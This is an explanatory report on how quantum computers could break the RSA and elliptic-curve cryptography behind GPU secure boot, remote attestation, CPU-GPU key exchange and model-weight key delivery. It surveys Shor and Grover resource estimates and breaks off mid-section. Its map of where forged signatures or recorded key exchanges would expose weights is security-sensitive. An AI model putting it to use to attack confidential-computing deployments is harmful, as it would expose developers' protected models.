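# Quantum threats to the cryptography behind chip attestation and AI security

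## What work does public-key cryptography do in AI chips and AI security?

In public-key cryptography, each party holds two mathematically linked keys, one published and one private. Anyone with the published key can check signatures made with the private key, or agree on a secret with its holder, even if the two have never met. Nearly all public-key cryptography in use today relies on either RSA or elliptic curves, and a large enough quantum computer running Shor's algorithm would break both.

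AI hardware uses public-key cryptography at most points where one party has to rely on another's machine. A data-centre chip runs only firmware that carries its maker's signature. A second kind of signature lets a remote customer confirm which chip they are connected to and what software it runs. The secret keys that protect a model's weights (the numbers that training produces, and the most valuable part of a model) are often sent over channels set up with a public-key exchange. Other parts of AI security use older, symmetric methods, which Shor's algorithm does not break, so the damage a quantum computer could do depends on where each method is used.

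### Basic concepts

Symmetric encryption uses the same secret key to scramble data, such as the contents of a backup drive, and to recover it. The standard algorithm is AES (Advanced Encryption Standard), usually with a key of 128 or 256 bits. AES is fast enough for terabytes of data, but a sender and recipient first need a separate way to share the key safely.

A hash function turns an input of any length into a short fingerprint of fixed length. SHA-384, for example, gives 384 bits whether the input is one word or a large firmware image, and changing one letter of the input gives a very different hash. Nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same SHA-384 hash, so comparing the hashes of two files is as good as comparing the files themselves.

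A digital signature ties a message to a private key. A phone maker, for example, signs an update by hashing it and combining the hash with its private key. Every phone holds the matching public key and installs the update only if the signature passes the check. In ECDSA, the most common elliptic-curve signature scheme, the private key is a large whole number *d* and the public key is the point *Q = dG*, where *G* is a fixed point on the curve and *dG* means *G* added to itself *d* times. Computing *Q* from *d* is quick, but ordinary computers can't feasibly recover *d* from *Q* on a curve such as P-384, whose numbers are 384 bits long. RSA relies instead on the difficulty of factoring. Its public key contains the product of two large primes, and an attacker who could factor that product could compute the private key.

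In key establishment, two parties agree on a shared secret key over an open channel, as a web browser does each time it opens a secure page. In the Diffie-Hellman method, the two sides first agree publicly on a prime and a base, say 23 and 5. One side picks the secret 3 and sends 5³ mod 23, which is 10. The other picks 7 and sends 5⁷ mod 23, which is 17. The first side then computes 17³ mod 23, the second computes 10⁷ mod 23, and both get 14. An eavesdropper sees 23, 5, 10 and 17 but neither secret exponent. Real systems use far larger numbers, or points on an elliptic curve, and feed the shared result into a symmetric cipher such as AES.

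A certificate is a signed statement that a particular public key belongs to a particular owner. A bank's website sends one to each visitor's browser, which checks the issuer's signature on it. The issuer's key may have a certificate too, forming a certificate chain that leads up to a root key the checker already holds. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on the security features of AMD's server processors, describes a chain of three levels. AMD keeps a root key in protected hardware and uses it only to sign one key per processor family. The family key signs a certificate for each chip, and the chip's key signs reports about the software the chip has loaded.

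### One GPU, from the factory to the model weights

Suppose a developer wants to run a private model in somebody else's data centre without letting the operator read it. The model will run on an NVIDIA GPU (graphics processing unit, the kind of chip that runs most large AI models) from the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, or its successor, Blackwell. Confidential computing is meant to protect the model by running it in a hardware-isolated area that the operator cannot read. Part of this area is a virtual machine on the CPU, and the rest is on the GPU.

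NVIDIA publishes only an outline of much of the design. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), Gu, Valdez and colleagues reconstructed it for the H100 by intercepting traffic between NVIDIA's software and the chip and comparing the results with patents and public documents.

During manufacture, NVIDIA burns a secret Device Identity Key into fuses on the GPU's silicon. Each chip gets a different key, which nobody can change afterwards. According to Gu and colleagues, only one security processor inside the GPU can read it. For Blackwell, NVIDIA states that the private signing key is never exposed to software, firmware or the host system. NVIDIA also issues a certificate for the key. The chain has five certificates: NVIDIA's root, one for the GPU model, one for the provisioning authority, one for the individual device, and one for a working key that the GPU derives when it starts.

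The signature algorithm in this chain is very probably ECDSA on P-384 with SHA-384, though the evidence is indirect and comes from related NVIDIA systems. NVIDIA's *API Documentation* for its certificate-status service includes a sample certificate for GH100, the chip inside the H100, with a P-384 key and an ECDSA signature. That certificate belongs to the server that handles queries about reference values, not to a GPU. NVIDIA (2025) also lists SHA-384 and P-384 as the attestation algorithms for its networking devices. It would be odd for the GPU's own reports to use a different curve. Some of these keys remain valid for many years. A wiki page of the IETF, the body that standardises internet protocols, reproduces an NVIDIA certificate for signing the reference values of network cards. It has a 384-bit elliptic-curve key and expires at the end of 2039.

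When the operator switches the machine on, the GPU goes through secure boot, in which each piece of code runs only if its signature is valid. Here the algorithm is RSA. *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot*, a guide for developers of an open-source driver for these GPUs, sets out the steps:

1. A small security processor starts from code in read-only memory, which nobody can alter, and finishes its own boot.
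2. The driver sends it the memory address of the next piece of firmware, together with a SHA-384 hash, a public key and a signature. The key and signature are of the type "RSA-3K", that is, RSA with numbers of about 3,000 bits.
3. The security processor checks the signature and starts the firmware, which then authenticates and loads the larger program that manages the GPU.

The public key arrives in the same message as the signature, so the check is useful only if the chip can independently recognise NVIDIA's key. Chips usually do this by permanently storing a hash of the key. An attacker with the matching private key could make the GPU accept any firmware.

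When the GPU boots, it also derives the key pair it will use to sign reports, called the Attestation Key. It derives this pair from its fused secret and measurements (hashes) of the firmware it has loaded, so different firmware gives a different key. The Device Identity Key then signs a certificate for the Attestation Key. This certificate links the GPU's reports to the factory.

The CPU and GPU also need an encrypted channel, because the operator can watch the PCIe connection between them. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes a Diffie-Hellman exchange between the driver on the CPU and the firmware on the GPU. The exchange uses SPDM (Security Protocol and Data Model), an industry protocol for authenticating hardware components, and produces a master secret. Gu and colleagues list the 44 keys that both ends derive from this secret on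 an H100, for different engines and directions of traffic. AES with 256-bit keys then protects the traffic, in a mode called GCM that encrypts the data and detects any tampering.

Alibaba Cloud's instructions for setting up such machines load a Linux module for elliptic-curve Diffie-Hellman before the NVIDIA driver, which suggests that this exchange, too, uses an elliptic curve. The driver offers no alternative to public-key cryptography. NVIDIA's *SPDM Object Module*, a file of driver source code from 2022 to 2024, allows one Diffie-Hellman session and no sessions that use a pre-shared symmetric key. The same file replaces the protocol library's certificate check with a stub that always returns "true" because, according to a comment in the code, checking the certificates is the verifier's job. Until a verifier has checked them, the driver has an encrypted connection but no proof that the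 device at the other end is a genuine GPU.

The verifier is a program that the developer runs inside the isolated virtual machine, or a service elsewhere. It sends the GPU a request for a report along with a random number, called a nonce. The signed report must contain the same number, so an attacker can't reuse an old one. This exchange is called remote attestation, and Gu and colleagues traced the verifier's checks. The verifier collects the five certificates and replaces the root certificate with its own local copy, because a compromised driver could have supplied a false one. It then checks every signature up to the root and queries an NVIDIA server to find out whether NVIDIA has revoked any of the certificates.

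The verifier then checks the report itself, which is signed with the Attestation Key and holds 64 records, each with a hash of some piece of firmware or configuration. The verifier downloads NVIDIA's reference values for that driver and firmware version and compares them with the records. Any mismatch causes the check to fail. The reference files have their own signatures and certificate chain, as do the revocation server's replies. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists separate checks for the signature and nonce of those replies. Someone able to forge ECDSA signatures could therefore attack in several places. For example, they could forge a report, or forge reference values that match a genuine report from doctored firmware.

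Even if the signature scheme is unbroken, a signature authenticates only what the chip measured. In a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a user reported loading a modified kernel driver and still passing the comparison with the reference values. Presumably the GPU measures only its own firmware, and the CPU's attestation has to cover code that runs on the CPU, which is one reason a careful customer asks for both attestations.

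Cloud services can do this checking for a developer. NVIDIA runs one that compares a GPU's evidence with the reference values. According to NVIDIA's *Introduction* to the service, it then issues a signed token that other software can accept. Intel has a service that verifies the CPU's report, forwards the GPU's evidence to NVIDIA and embeds NVIDIA's token in its own. A developer who uses Intel's service for both chips relies on signatures from both companies.

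At this point the model weights are still encrypted in storage, and a key service that the developer controls holds the AES key. Once the CPU and GPU both pass attestation, the service releases the key to the isolated virtual machine. It can send the key over TLS, the protocol that secures web pages, or encrypt it to a public key that the virtual machine generated and included in its signed report. Both methods rely on public-key cryptography to deliver the key securely. The virtual machine then decrypts the weights and sends them to the GPU through the AES-encrypted session.

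After that, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), the hardware protects the weights on the CPU, on the link between CPU and GPU, in GPU memory and on the connections between GPUs. But Nertney and Mandakolathur note that traffic between Hopper GPUs stays unencrypted. Under IETF's *TDX+C-GPU EAR profile* (2026), a draft format for joint CPU and GPU attestation results, a result describes the machine only at the moment of the check, so the whole attestation has to run again if the operator later plugs in another GPU.

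### Licences, signed models and stored weights

A hardware licence is a signed message that enables or limits some function of a chip the customer already has. The chip holds the issuer's public key and uses it to check the signature before changing the setting. It usually also checks that the licence is for that particular chip and has not expired. NVIDIA's GPUs already have settings that a licence could control. The driver guide describes an interface for changing a device's configuration without new firmware, and its examples include confidential-computing mode and the links between GPUs. This interface is not a licensing scheme, but some proposals for governing AI chips would use licences to control settings like these. An attacker who could forge the issuer's signature could make the chip accept a fake licence.

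Model signing lets people who download a model check that nobody swapped its files or added a backdoor to them after the publisher signed them. The publisher hashes each weight file, lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest. The user recomputes the hashes and checks the signature, much as the GPU's verifier does with NVIDIA's reference files. Signing does not keep the weights secret, but openly published weights don't need secrecy.

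Encrypted storage keeps model weights secret, mostly through symmetric cryptography. Disk encryption on Linux commonly uses LUKS, which Gu and colleagues mention as the standard choice for virtual machines of this kind, with a cipher such as AES. A thief who copies the disk gets hundreds of gigabytes of data that is unreadable without the key. The weak point is that key, a few dozen bytes long, which the owner has to store somewhere and sometimes send to another machine. If the owner sends it under RSA or elliptic-curve encryption, a thief with a quantum computer can attack that message instead of AES.

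### Loss of secrecy and loss of authenticity

An attacker who breaks key establishment can read the encrypted traffic, even if it was recorded years earlier. A data-centre operator could record the Diffie-Hellman exchange between CPU and GPU today, along with the encrypted traffic that follows. Once the operator had a quantum computer, they could compute the master secret, derive the 44 keys and read everything that crossed the link, including model weights. This is usually called "harvest now, decrypt later". Replacing the algorithm afterwards does not protect traffic that has already been recorded.

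An attacker who breaks a signature scheme can pass off fake firmware, reports or licences as genuine. The damage starts on the day of the break, so if a verifier checked a GPU in 2026, breaking ECDSA later would not make that result wrong. The risk, called "trust now, forge later", comes from keys that people still rely on after the break, especially those that a manufacturer has fixed in silicon.

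Attestation reports have already been forged without a quantum computer. *AMD SEV-SNP* describes how researchers used software alone to extract the secret seed behind the chip key on AMD's Milan processors, which was enough to forge reports for any firmware version on the affected chips. Forged reports can also compromise secrecy, because a key service that accepts one will release the key to the model weights, even though nobody has broken any encryption.

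The table sorts the functions by the method each rests on. "Probable" marks an algorithm inferred from related NVIDIA products or from set-up instructions.

| Function | Rests on | Algorithm | A break costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure boot of GPU firmware | Signature | RSA, about 3,000 bits, with SHA-384 | Authenticity |
| Device certificates and attestation report | Signature | ECDSA on P-384 (probable) | Authenticity, then secrecy if a key service accepts a forged report |
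| Reference values and revocation replies | Signature | ECDSA on P-384 | Authenticity |
| Setting up the CPU–GPU session | Key establishment | Diffie-Hellman, on an elliptic curve (probable) | Secrecy, including that of recorded traffic |
| Traffic within the CPU–GPU session | Symmetric encryption | AES-GCM, 256 bits | Secrecy and authenticity |
| Sending the weight key to the machine | Key establishment or public-key encryption | Varies; commonly elliptic-curve Diffie-Hellman within TLS | Secrecy, including that of recorded traffic |
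| Hardware licences | Signature | Varies by maker | Authenticity |
| Model signing | Signature | Varies by publisher | Authenticity |
| Stored weights | Symmetric encryption | Commonly AES | Secrecy |

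## How does a quantum computer break RSA and elliptic curves, and how large must it be?

A quantum computer breaks RSA by finding how often a certain sequence of numbers repeats. This is infeasible for an ordinary computer when the numbers are as long as an RSA key, but a large enough quantum computer could do it in days or hours. Cryptographers call such a machine a cryptographically relevant quantum computer, or CRQC. Peter Shor published the method in 1994, together with a version for discrete logarithms, the problem behind Diffie-Hellman and elliptic-curve cryptography.

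The size of the quantum computer needed depends on the circuit design, the hardware quality and how long the attacker is willing to wait. For RSA with 2048-bit keys, the usual benchmark, estimates fell from about a billion physical qubits in 2012 to under a million in 2025. Several designs from 2026 need far fewer qubits, but they rely on hardware that is harder to build.

### Factoring by finding a period

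For N = 15, we can pick a number that shares no factor with it, such as a = 7. Dividing successive powers of 7 by 15 leaves the remainders 7, 4, 13, 1, and then 7, 4, 13, 1 again. The sequence repeats every four steps, so the period is 4.

This means that 7⁴ leaves remainder 1, so 7⁴ − 1 is a multiple of 15. Because the period is even, 7⁴ − 1 splits into (7² − 1)(7² + 1), which is 48 × 50. The number 15 divides this product but divides neither 48 nor 50, so each of them shares one prime factor with 15. Those factors are the greatest common divisors gcd(48, 15) = 3 and gcd(50, 15) = 5. An ordinary computer finds greatest common divisors quickly even for numbers of thousands of bits, so the only hard step is finding the period.

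Some choices of a fail, and the attacker then tries another. For example, the powers of 14 modulo 15 are 14, 1, 14, 1, with period 2, and the same recipe gives gcd(13, 15) = 1 and gcd(15, 15) = 15, which are only the trivial factors of 15. *Building Shor's Algorithm in Lean* (2026), a computer-checked formalisation of the attacks on RSA-2048 and the P-256 curve, allows each attempt to fail with probability at most one half, so the probability that at least one of three independent attempts succeeds is at least 7/8.

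### What the quantum Fourier transform contributes

A qubit can be in a superposition, a weighted combination of 0 and 1. A register of 8 qubits can be in a superposition of all 256 numbers from 0 to 255. If these numbers are values of an exponent x, one pass through a circuit can compute 7ˣ mod 15 for all of them and put the results in a second register. This is useless on its own because a measurement returns only one random exponent and its result.

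Suppose the attacker measures the second register and gets 4. The first register then holds only the exponents that give 4, which are 2, 6, 10 and so on up to 254. They are four apart, and that spacing is the period. Measuring the first register now would not reveal the spacing, because it would give only one of these exponents, perhaps 110. In a second run, the second register might give a different result, and the first register might then give an exponent from a different set, such as 57.

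The quantum Fourier transform lets a single reading reveal the spacing between the exponents. Each exponent x contributes a small arrow to every possible outcome y, at an angle of xy/256 of a full turn. The exponents are four apart, so for y = 64 each step from one exponent to the next turns the arrow by exactly one full turn, and all the arrows point the same way and add up. For y = 10, each step turns the arrow by 40/256 of a turn, so the arrows point in all directions and cancel. Only the outcomes 0, 64, 128 and 192 remain, whatever the starting exponent was.

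If the attacker reads 192, then 192/256 = 3/4, and the denominator, 4, is the period. Reading 64 gives 1/4, which has the same denominator. Reading 128 gives 1/2, which suggests a period of 2, but that fails a quick check because 7² leaves a remainder of 4 instead of 1. Reading 0 gives no information about the period, so the attacker runs the circuit again. For larger numbers, the result is usually close to the right fraction but not equal to it, and a classical method called continued fractions recovers the denominator. AES has no known repeating structure of this kind, and the main quantum attack on it, Grover's algorithm, gives a much smaller speed-up.

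Recent designs use a shortcut that Martin Ekerå and Johan Håstad found in 2017. *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million noisy qubits* (Gidney, 2025) applies it as follows. If N = pq, then for a random g the numbers g^(N−1) and g^(p+q−2) leave the same remainder modulo N. The quantum computer looks for the exponent p + q − 2, which has only about half as many digits as N. For N = 15 the exponent is 6, so the primes add up to 8 and multiply to 15, which makes them 3 and 5. A shorter exponent means a smaller register and fewer multiplications, but the attacker has to combine several runs, about nine in Gidney's version.

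### From factoring to elliptic curves

To recover an elliptic-curve private key *d* from the public key *Q = dG*, the quantum computer puts two numbers, *u* and *v*, into superposition and computes the point *uG + vQ*. This equals *(u + dv)G*, so raising *u* by *d* and lowering *v* by 1 leaves the point unchanged. The points therefore repeat across the two-dimensional grid of *(u, v)* values, and the direction in which they repeat determines *d*.

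A Fourier transform on both registers makes that direction readable. In the ideal case, the measurement returns a pair (*s*, *t*) with *t = ds* modulo the number of points in the group. In a toy group of seven points with *d* = 3, the result might be (2, 6), and dividing 6 by 2 gives *d*. For real curves, a single run gives the key more than half the time, according to *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (Schrottenloher, 2026).

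Almost all of the computation is ordinary arithmetic carried out in superposition: multiplication modulo N for RSA, and point addition for curves. The Fourier transform is a small part. Schrottenloher's circuit for a 256-bit curve takes *u* and *v* in pieces of 16 bits. For each piece, it looks up a precomputed point in a table and adds it to a running total. The full computation takes 28 such additions. The circuit can measure the qubits that hold one piece and reuse them for the next, so it doesn't need to store *u* and *v* in full.

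### Logical qubits, Toffoli gates and running time

Most estimates assume that about one gate in a thousand fails. Shor's algorithm for RSA-2048 takes billions of gates, so the machine has to correct errors as it runs. It can't keep a backup, because an unknown quantum state can't be copied, and it can't check a qubit for errors by measuring it directly, because that destroys the qubit's superposition.

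A quantum computer corrects errors by spreading one logical qubit over many physical ones and repeatedly measuring parities, which show whether small groups of qubits still agree without revealing the value they store. When a parity changes, an ordinary computer works out where the error probably happened. Two kinds of parity are needed because a qubit can undergo a bit flip (0 becomes 1) or a phase flip (the sign between the two parts of a superposition changes).

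The surface code does this on a flat grid in which each qubit interacts only with its neighbours. Its strength is measured by its distance, the smallest number of physical errors that can change the logical qubit without showing up in the parities. Gidney uses distance 25 and allows 1,352 physical qubits for each logical qubit in active use. Idle logical qubits need only 430 physical qubits each, because an extra layer of checks allows them to be packed more densely.

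Researchers usually measure the length of a quantum computation by counting its Toffoli gates. A Toffoli gate flips a third bit if the first two are both 1, so it is the quantum counterpart of the AND gates in an ordinary processor's adders. The surface code handles many other gates with little overhead, but each Toffoli uses up "magic states", which a separate part of the machine has to prepare and purify.

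*How Small Can a Single Shor Run Be?* (Guang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) defines the volume of a run as the number of logical qubits multiplied by the number of Toffoli gates. The error rate per logical qubit and gate has to stay well below one divided by that volume. Gidney does a similar calculation with time steps instead of gates. Some 1,600 logical qubits running for 12 hours, with a million rounds of error correction per second, give about 7 × 10¹³ opportunities for a logical error. If the probability of an error at each one is 10⁻¹⁵, about 93% of runs finish without any.

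An attacker can trade machine size against running time, because more qubits allow more magic-state factories and more gates in parallel. *Shared Lookups and Lazy Residues* (2026), which presents new factoring circuits, gives two versions of the same attack on RSA-2048, one taking 2.66 days with one million physical qubits and the other 16.2 hours with 3.18 million. Some trades are very poor, such as a 2024 design by Chevignard, Fouque and Schrottenloher that needed about a sixth of the logical qubits of the best 2019 circuit but roughly a thousand times as many Toffoli gates.

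### RSA-2048 on comparable hardware

Estimates from different years are most fairly compared when they make the same assumptions. The usual assumptions are a flat grid of superconducting qubits with nearest-neighbour connections, one error per thousand gates, a surface-code cycle of 1 microsecond, and a control system that reacts within 10 microseconds. The 2012 surface-code paper by Austin Fowler and colleagues is usually cited for an estimate of about a billion physical qubits. Gidney and Ekerå (2019) reduced this to 20 million in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours*.

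Gidney's 2025 paper keeps the 2019 assumptions and estimates 897,864 qubits and 4.96 days, which he rounds up to a million qubits and a week to leave some slack. About 550,000 of those qubits store the idle exponent register, 177,000 hold the numbers in active use, and 170,000 do the computing and make magic states. Schrottenloher attributes a factor of about four in the twentyfold drop in qubits to better logical circuits and the rest to a better physical layout. The smaller machine is slower than the 2019 design, which would have finished in eight hours.

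Two papers from November 2026 improve on this mainly in speed. *Shared Lookups and Lazy Residues* and *Reducing RSA-2048 Factoring Resources Below One Billion Toffolis* (2026), whose circuits came out of a search with language models, both use fewer than a billion Toffoli gates, compared with Gidney's 6.5 billion. The first would take 2.66 days on a million physical qubits.

Gidney saw no way to cut the qubit count by another factor of ten without changing the physical assumptions, and so far nobody seems to have done it. Ivezic (2026), in *Qubit Yield Is Missing From Headline CRQC Estimates*, points out that Gidney's figure also assumes a grid with no defective qubits, so a real chip would need some more.

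### Smaller machines on different hardware

The lower figures from 2026 come from changing the hardware. *The Pinnacle Architecture* (Webster, Berent and colleagues, 2026), from the Sydney company Iceberg Quantum, estimates that breaking RSA-2048 would take fewer than 100,000 physical qubits and about a month. It assumes the usual error rate and cycle time but replaces the surface code with quantum low-density parity-check (qLDPC) codes. Each parity check in these codes still involves only a few qubits, but those qubits can be further apart. This lets one block hold many logical qubits, which greatly reduces the number of physical qubits needed.

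The Pinnacle design is hard to wire. Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026) write in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* that it needs ten connections per qubit, in a layout that does not fit on a flat surface, and that its codes still lack efficient decoders and extensive simulation. Most of them work at Google, which builds flat chips with four connections per qubit, so they have a stake in the matter. But their objection is specific, and a flat chip with more qubits may well be easier to make than a smaller chip with Pinnacle's wiring.

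Neutral atoms avoid the wiring problem, because lasers can pick up the atoms and move them next to each other. Cain, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits*, use codes that pack 1,480 logical qubits into 5,278 atoms. The team, from the company Oratomic and two Californian universities, describes several machines for attacking a 256-bit curve:

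- The smallest has 9,739 atoms. At the paper's own timings per gate, it would run for about two and a half years.
- A version with 11,961 atoms would take about 264 days.
- A version with about 26,000 atoms would take 10 days, if it could carry out up to 130 Toffoli gates in parallel. The evidence for this kind of parallelism comes from simulations of about ten simultaneous measurements.

For RSA-2048, their fastest design uses about 102,000 atoms and runs for 97 days. All these times assume an error-correction cycle of 1 millisecond, which is a thousand times slower than for superconducting qubits but still faster than in recent experiments, where a cycle took several milliseconds, partly because measuring atoms is slow. *Factoring 2048 bit RSA integers with a half-million-qubit modular atomic processor* (2026) gives a time of 1 to 10 milliseconds to measure an atom and keep it ready for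 use. Faster measurements lose or heat the atom, and replacing or recooling it takes about another millisecond.

*Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates that 22,593 qubits could break RSA-2048 in 3.14 days, or 21,188 in about eight days. Most of the team work at Alice & Bob, a French company that builds cat qubits, a type of superconducting qubit in which bit flips are very rare. If there are no bit flips, the error-correcting code only has to correct phase flips, which takes far fewer qubits. But for RSA-2048, each qubit would have to go about a hundred years between bit flips, far longer than anyone has measured. With one bit flip per hour, the estimate rises to about 45,000 qubits.

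### Why 256-bit curves fall before RSA-2048

On an ordinary computer, the best attacks on elliptic curves are much slower than the best factoring methods, so curves can use far shorter keys. A 256-bit curve is about as strong as 3072-bit RSA against these attacks. The short key becomes a weakness against Shor's algorithm, because the amount of computation the algorithm needs depends on the length of the numbers. *Improved quantum circuits for elliptic curve discrete logarithms* (2020) noted that curves were easier for a quantum computer to break than RSA with similar classical security.

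In March 2026, Babbush and colleagues estimated the resources needed to break secp256k1, the 256-bit elliptic curve that Bitcoin uses. The smaller of their two circuits fits in 1,200 logical qubits and uses 90 million Toffoli gates. The faster one uses 70 million gates but needs 1,450 qubits. Gidney's RSA-2048 circuit uses a similar number of logical qubits, 1,399, but at least seventy times as many Toffoli gates. A circuit with fewer gates takes less time to run and can tolerate a higher logical error rate, so each logical qubit needs fewer physical qubits.

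Babbush and colleagues calculate that, on hardware like that in Gidney's estimate, the attack would need fewer than 500,000 physical qubits and take 18 to 23 minutes. Half of the computation depends only on the curve, so the machine can do that half in advance. From this "primed" state, it needs 9 to 12 minutes after it receives a public key. *Quantum Horizon* (2026) cites a 2022 estimate of about 317 million physical qubits to break the same curve within an hour.

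Google withheld its circuits, but Schrottenloher published an independent design in June with about 1.5% more qubits and 6.5 to 10% fewer Toffoli gates, so accepting the figures doesn't require trusting Google. The estimates have kept falling since. Guang and colleagues list a November design with 1,457 logical qubits and about 27.5 million Toffoli gates. *Sub-900-Qubit secp256k1 Circuit Within Google's Bound* (Ivezic, 2026) describes a circuit for point addition, the main step, with 893 qubits and no more gates than Google's.

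Guang and colleagues also show how to split the attack into 102 shorter runs, each with 1,246 logical qubits and 11.9 million Toffoli gates. This takes almost nine times as much total work as their baseline, a single-run design that may need up to three attempts. But each run has about a quarter of the baseline's volume, so a machine that can't stay free of errors long enough for the full attack might still complete it as a series of shorter runs.

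The table gives the main estimates. They assume about one error per thousand gates, apart from the cat-qubit estimates, which assume one phase flip per two thousand.

| Estimate | Target | Physical qubits | Running time | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fowler and colleagues, 2012 | RSA-2048 | About 1 billion | – | Surface code on a flat grid |
| Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | RSA-2048 | 20 million | 8 hours | Surface code on a flat grid, 1 µs cycle |
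| Gidney, May 2025 | RSA-2048 | Under 1 million | Under a week | Same as 2019 |
| *Shared Lookups and Lazy Residues*, November 2026 | RSA-2048 | 1 million, or 3.18 million | 2.66 days, or 16.2 hours | Gidney's model |
| Webster and colleagues, February 2026 | RSA-2048 | Under 100,000 | About a month | qLDPC codes with longer connections, 1 µs cycle |
| Cain and colleagues, March 2026 | RSA-2048 | About 102,000 | 97 days | Movable atoms, 1 ms cycle |
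| Pappalardo and colleagues, October 2026 | RSA-2048 | 22,593 | 3.14 days | Cat qubits without bit flips, 1 µs cycle |
| Babbush and colleagues, March 2026 | 256-bit curve | Under 500,000 | 18 to 23 minutes | Close to Gidney's model |
| Cain and colleagues, March 2026 | 256-bit curve | 11,961, or about 26,000 | 264 days, or 10 days | Movable atoms, 1 ms cycle |
| Pappalardo and colleagues, October 2026 | 256-bit curve | 29,588 | About 1 hour | Cat qubits without bit flips, 1 µs cycle |

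### What the keys in AI chips would need

The keys that matter for NVIDIA's GPUs are RSA keys of about 3,000 bits for firmware and, probably, P-384 keys for attestation reports. Google's and Schrottenloher's published gate counts stop at 256-bit curves, but Schrottenloher's formulas allow a rough extrapolation to 384 bits.

The number of logical qubits grows almost in proportion to the key length, which gives about 1,800 for P-384. The number of point additions rises from 28 to 44, and the arithmetic in each addition grows with the square of the key length, a factor of 2.25. The safest starting point is Schrottenloher's generic circuit, which works for any prime and uses about 106 million Toffoli gates at 256 bits. His other circuit uses fewer gates by exploiting the special form of secp256k1's prime, and it is unclear how much of that saving would carry over to P-384. The generic circuit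 needs about 365 million Toffoli gates for P-384, 3.4 times as many as at 256 bits. The growth rate in *Improved quantum circuits for elliptic curve discrete logarithms* gives a similar factor, 3.1.

At the speed Babbush and colleagues assume, about 15 microseconds per Toffoli gate, the attack on P-384 would take roughly an hour and a half. It would need 50% more logical qubits than the attack on a 256-bit curve, which would raise Google's estimate of half a million physical qubits to 750,000. The longer run also needs slightly stronger error correction, so a reasonable guess is 750,000 to 900,000. Moving from a 256-bit curve to P-384 therefore less than doubles the size of the machine an attacker needs.

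Gidney estimates that breaking 3072-bit RSA would take 2,043 logical qubits and 19 billion Toffoli gates, about three times as many gates as for RSA-2048. With his layout and code distances, that would mean about 1.2 million physical qubits and a little over two weeks. On a superconducting machine, the key that signs a GPU's attestation reports would probably be broken before the key that signs its firmware, because a machine of similar size would need an afternoon for the attestation key and more than two weeks for the firmware key.

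Running time matters less for chips than for Bitcoin, where a thief may have only about ten minutes to forge a payment before the network records the real one. A chip maker's root key can stay in use for many years, and an attacker who recovers it once can certify any number of fake devices. Even a neutral-atom machine that took months to recover each key would be fast enough.

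## Does the encryption of stored model weights survive?

The encryption of stored weights survives provided that nobody ever sent or stored the key under RSA or elliptic-curve encryption, which a quantum computer could break with Shor's algorithm. Recovering the key that way would be much easier than attacking AES, the cipher usually used for the weights themselves. Shor's algorithm does not help against AES, so the attacker would have to search for the key, using a method that Lov Grover published in 1996. Grover's search needs far fewer steps than trying keys one by one, but at one microsecond per step, a million quantum computers would still take about 460 years to find one 128-bit key.

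### How Grover's search works

An attacker who steals an encrypted file can usually guess a few bytes of the original, such as a standard file header. The attacker can then test a key by decrypting the start of the file and checking whether the header appears. A *k*-bit key has N = 2^*k* possible values, and an ordinary computer has to test about half of them on average to find the right one.

A quantum computer can hold all N keys in superposition, each with a weight called its amplitude. The probability of reading out a particular key is the square of its amplitude, and at the start all the amplitudes are equal. Each step of Grover's search then does two things:

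1. It tests all the keys in superposition and flips the sign of the correct key's amplitude.
2. It reflects every amplitude about the average, so that an amplitude that was 0.1 above the average ends up 0.1 below it.

With four keys, every amplitude starts at 1/2. The flip changes the correct key's amplitude to −1/2, which lowers the average to 1/4. The reflection then takes the three wrong keys from 1/2 to 0 and the correct key from −1/2 to 1, so a measurement after one step always gives the correct key.

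Each step of Grover's algorithm rotates the quantum state by about 2/√N radians, where N is the number of possible keys. The state has to turn π/2 radians in total, which takes about (π/4)√N steps, or (π/4)·2^(*k*/2) for a *k*-bit key. The steps have to run one after another because each starts from the state that the previous one produced. Zalka proved in *Grover's quantum searching algorithm is optimal* that no quantum algorithm can do better if it can only test keys.

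### Why more machines help so little

The common claim that quantum computers "halve" the length of AES keys comes from the square root in this formula. The claim is misleading because it equates AES-128 with a 64-bit key, which ordinary computers can find by searching. Unlike ordinary computers, quantum computers can't split such a search efficiently among many machines.

If M quantum computers split the keys, each has N/M keys to search and needs (π/4)√(N/M) steps, so the attack runs only √M times faster. Using 65,536 quantum computers makes the search 256 times faster but takes 256 times as much total work, whereas 65,536 ordinary computers would make an ordinary search 65,536 times faster with no extra total work. The table assumes one microsecond per step.

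| | AES-128 | AES-256 |
|---|---|---|
| Steps in sequence | 1.4 × 10¹⁹ | 2.7 × 10³⁸ |
| Time on one machine | 460,000 years | 8.5 × 10²⁴ years |
| Time on a million machines | 460 years | 8.5 × 10²¹ years |
| Machines needed to finish in 10 years | 2.1 billion | 7 × 10⁴⁷ |

Zalka also proved that splitting up the keys is the best way to run the search in parallel. *Asymptotic bounds on quantum partial search algorithm and its applications* (2026) tries a related method that finds only part of the answer, but gets no improvement over the usual parallel schemes. AI systems have found parallel search programs that need up to 1.22 times fewer rounds, but only when any of several answers would do. Karagiannis (2026), in *Machine-Checked Depth-Constrained Costs for Grover Attacks on AES and SHA-2*, calculates that these programs gain nothing against a single AES key.

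An attacker also can't save a long Grover search to disk and resume it later, as Sarah D. and Peter C. point out in *On the practical cost of Grover for AES key recovery* (UK National Cyber Security Centre, 2024). If the machine loses its quantum state after nine years, the search has to start over.

### Gate counts and NIST's depth limits

An attack would take far longer than one microsecond per step, because each step runs a whole AES encryption on qubits and then reverses it so that the machine can reuse the qubits. In their estimate for elliptic curves, Babbush and colleagues assumed about 15 microseconds for a single Toffoli gate.

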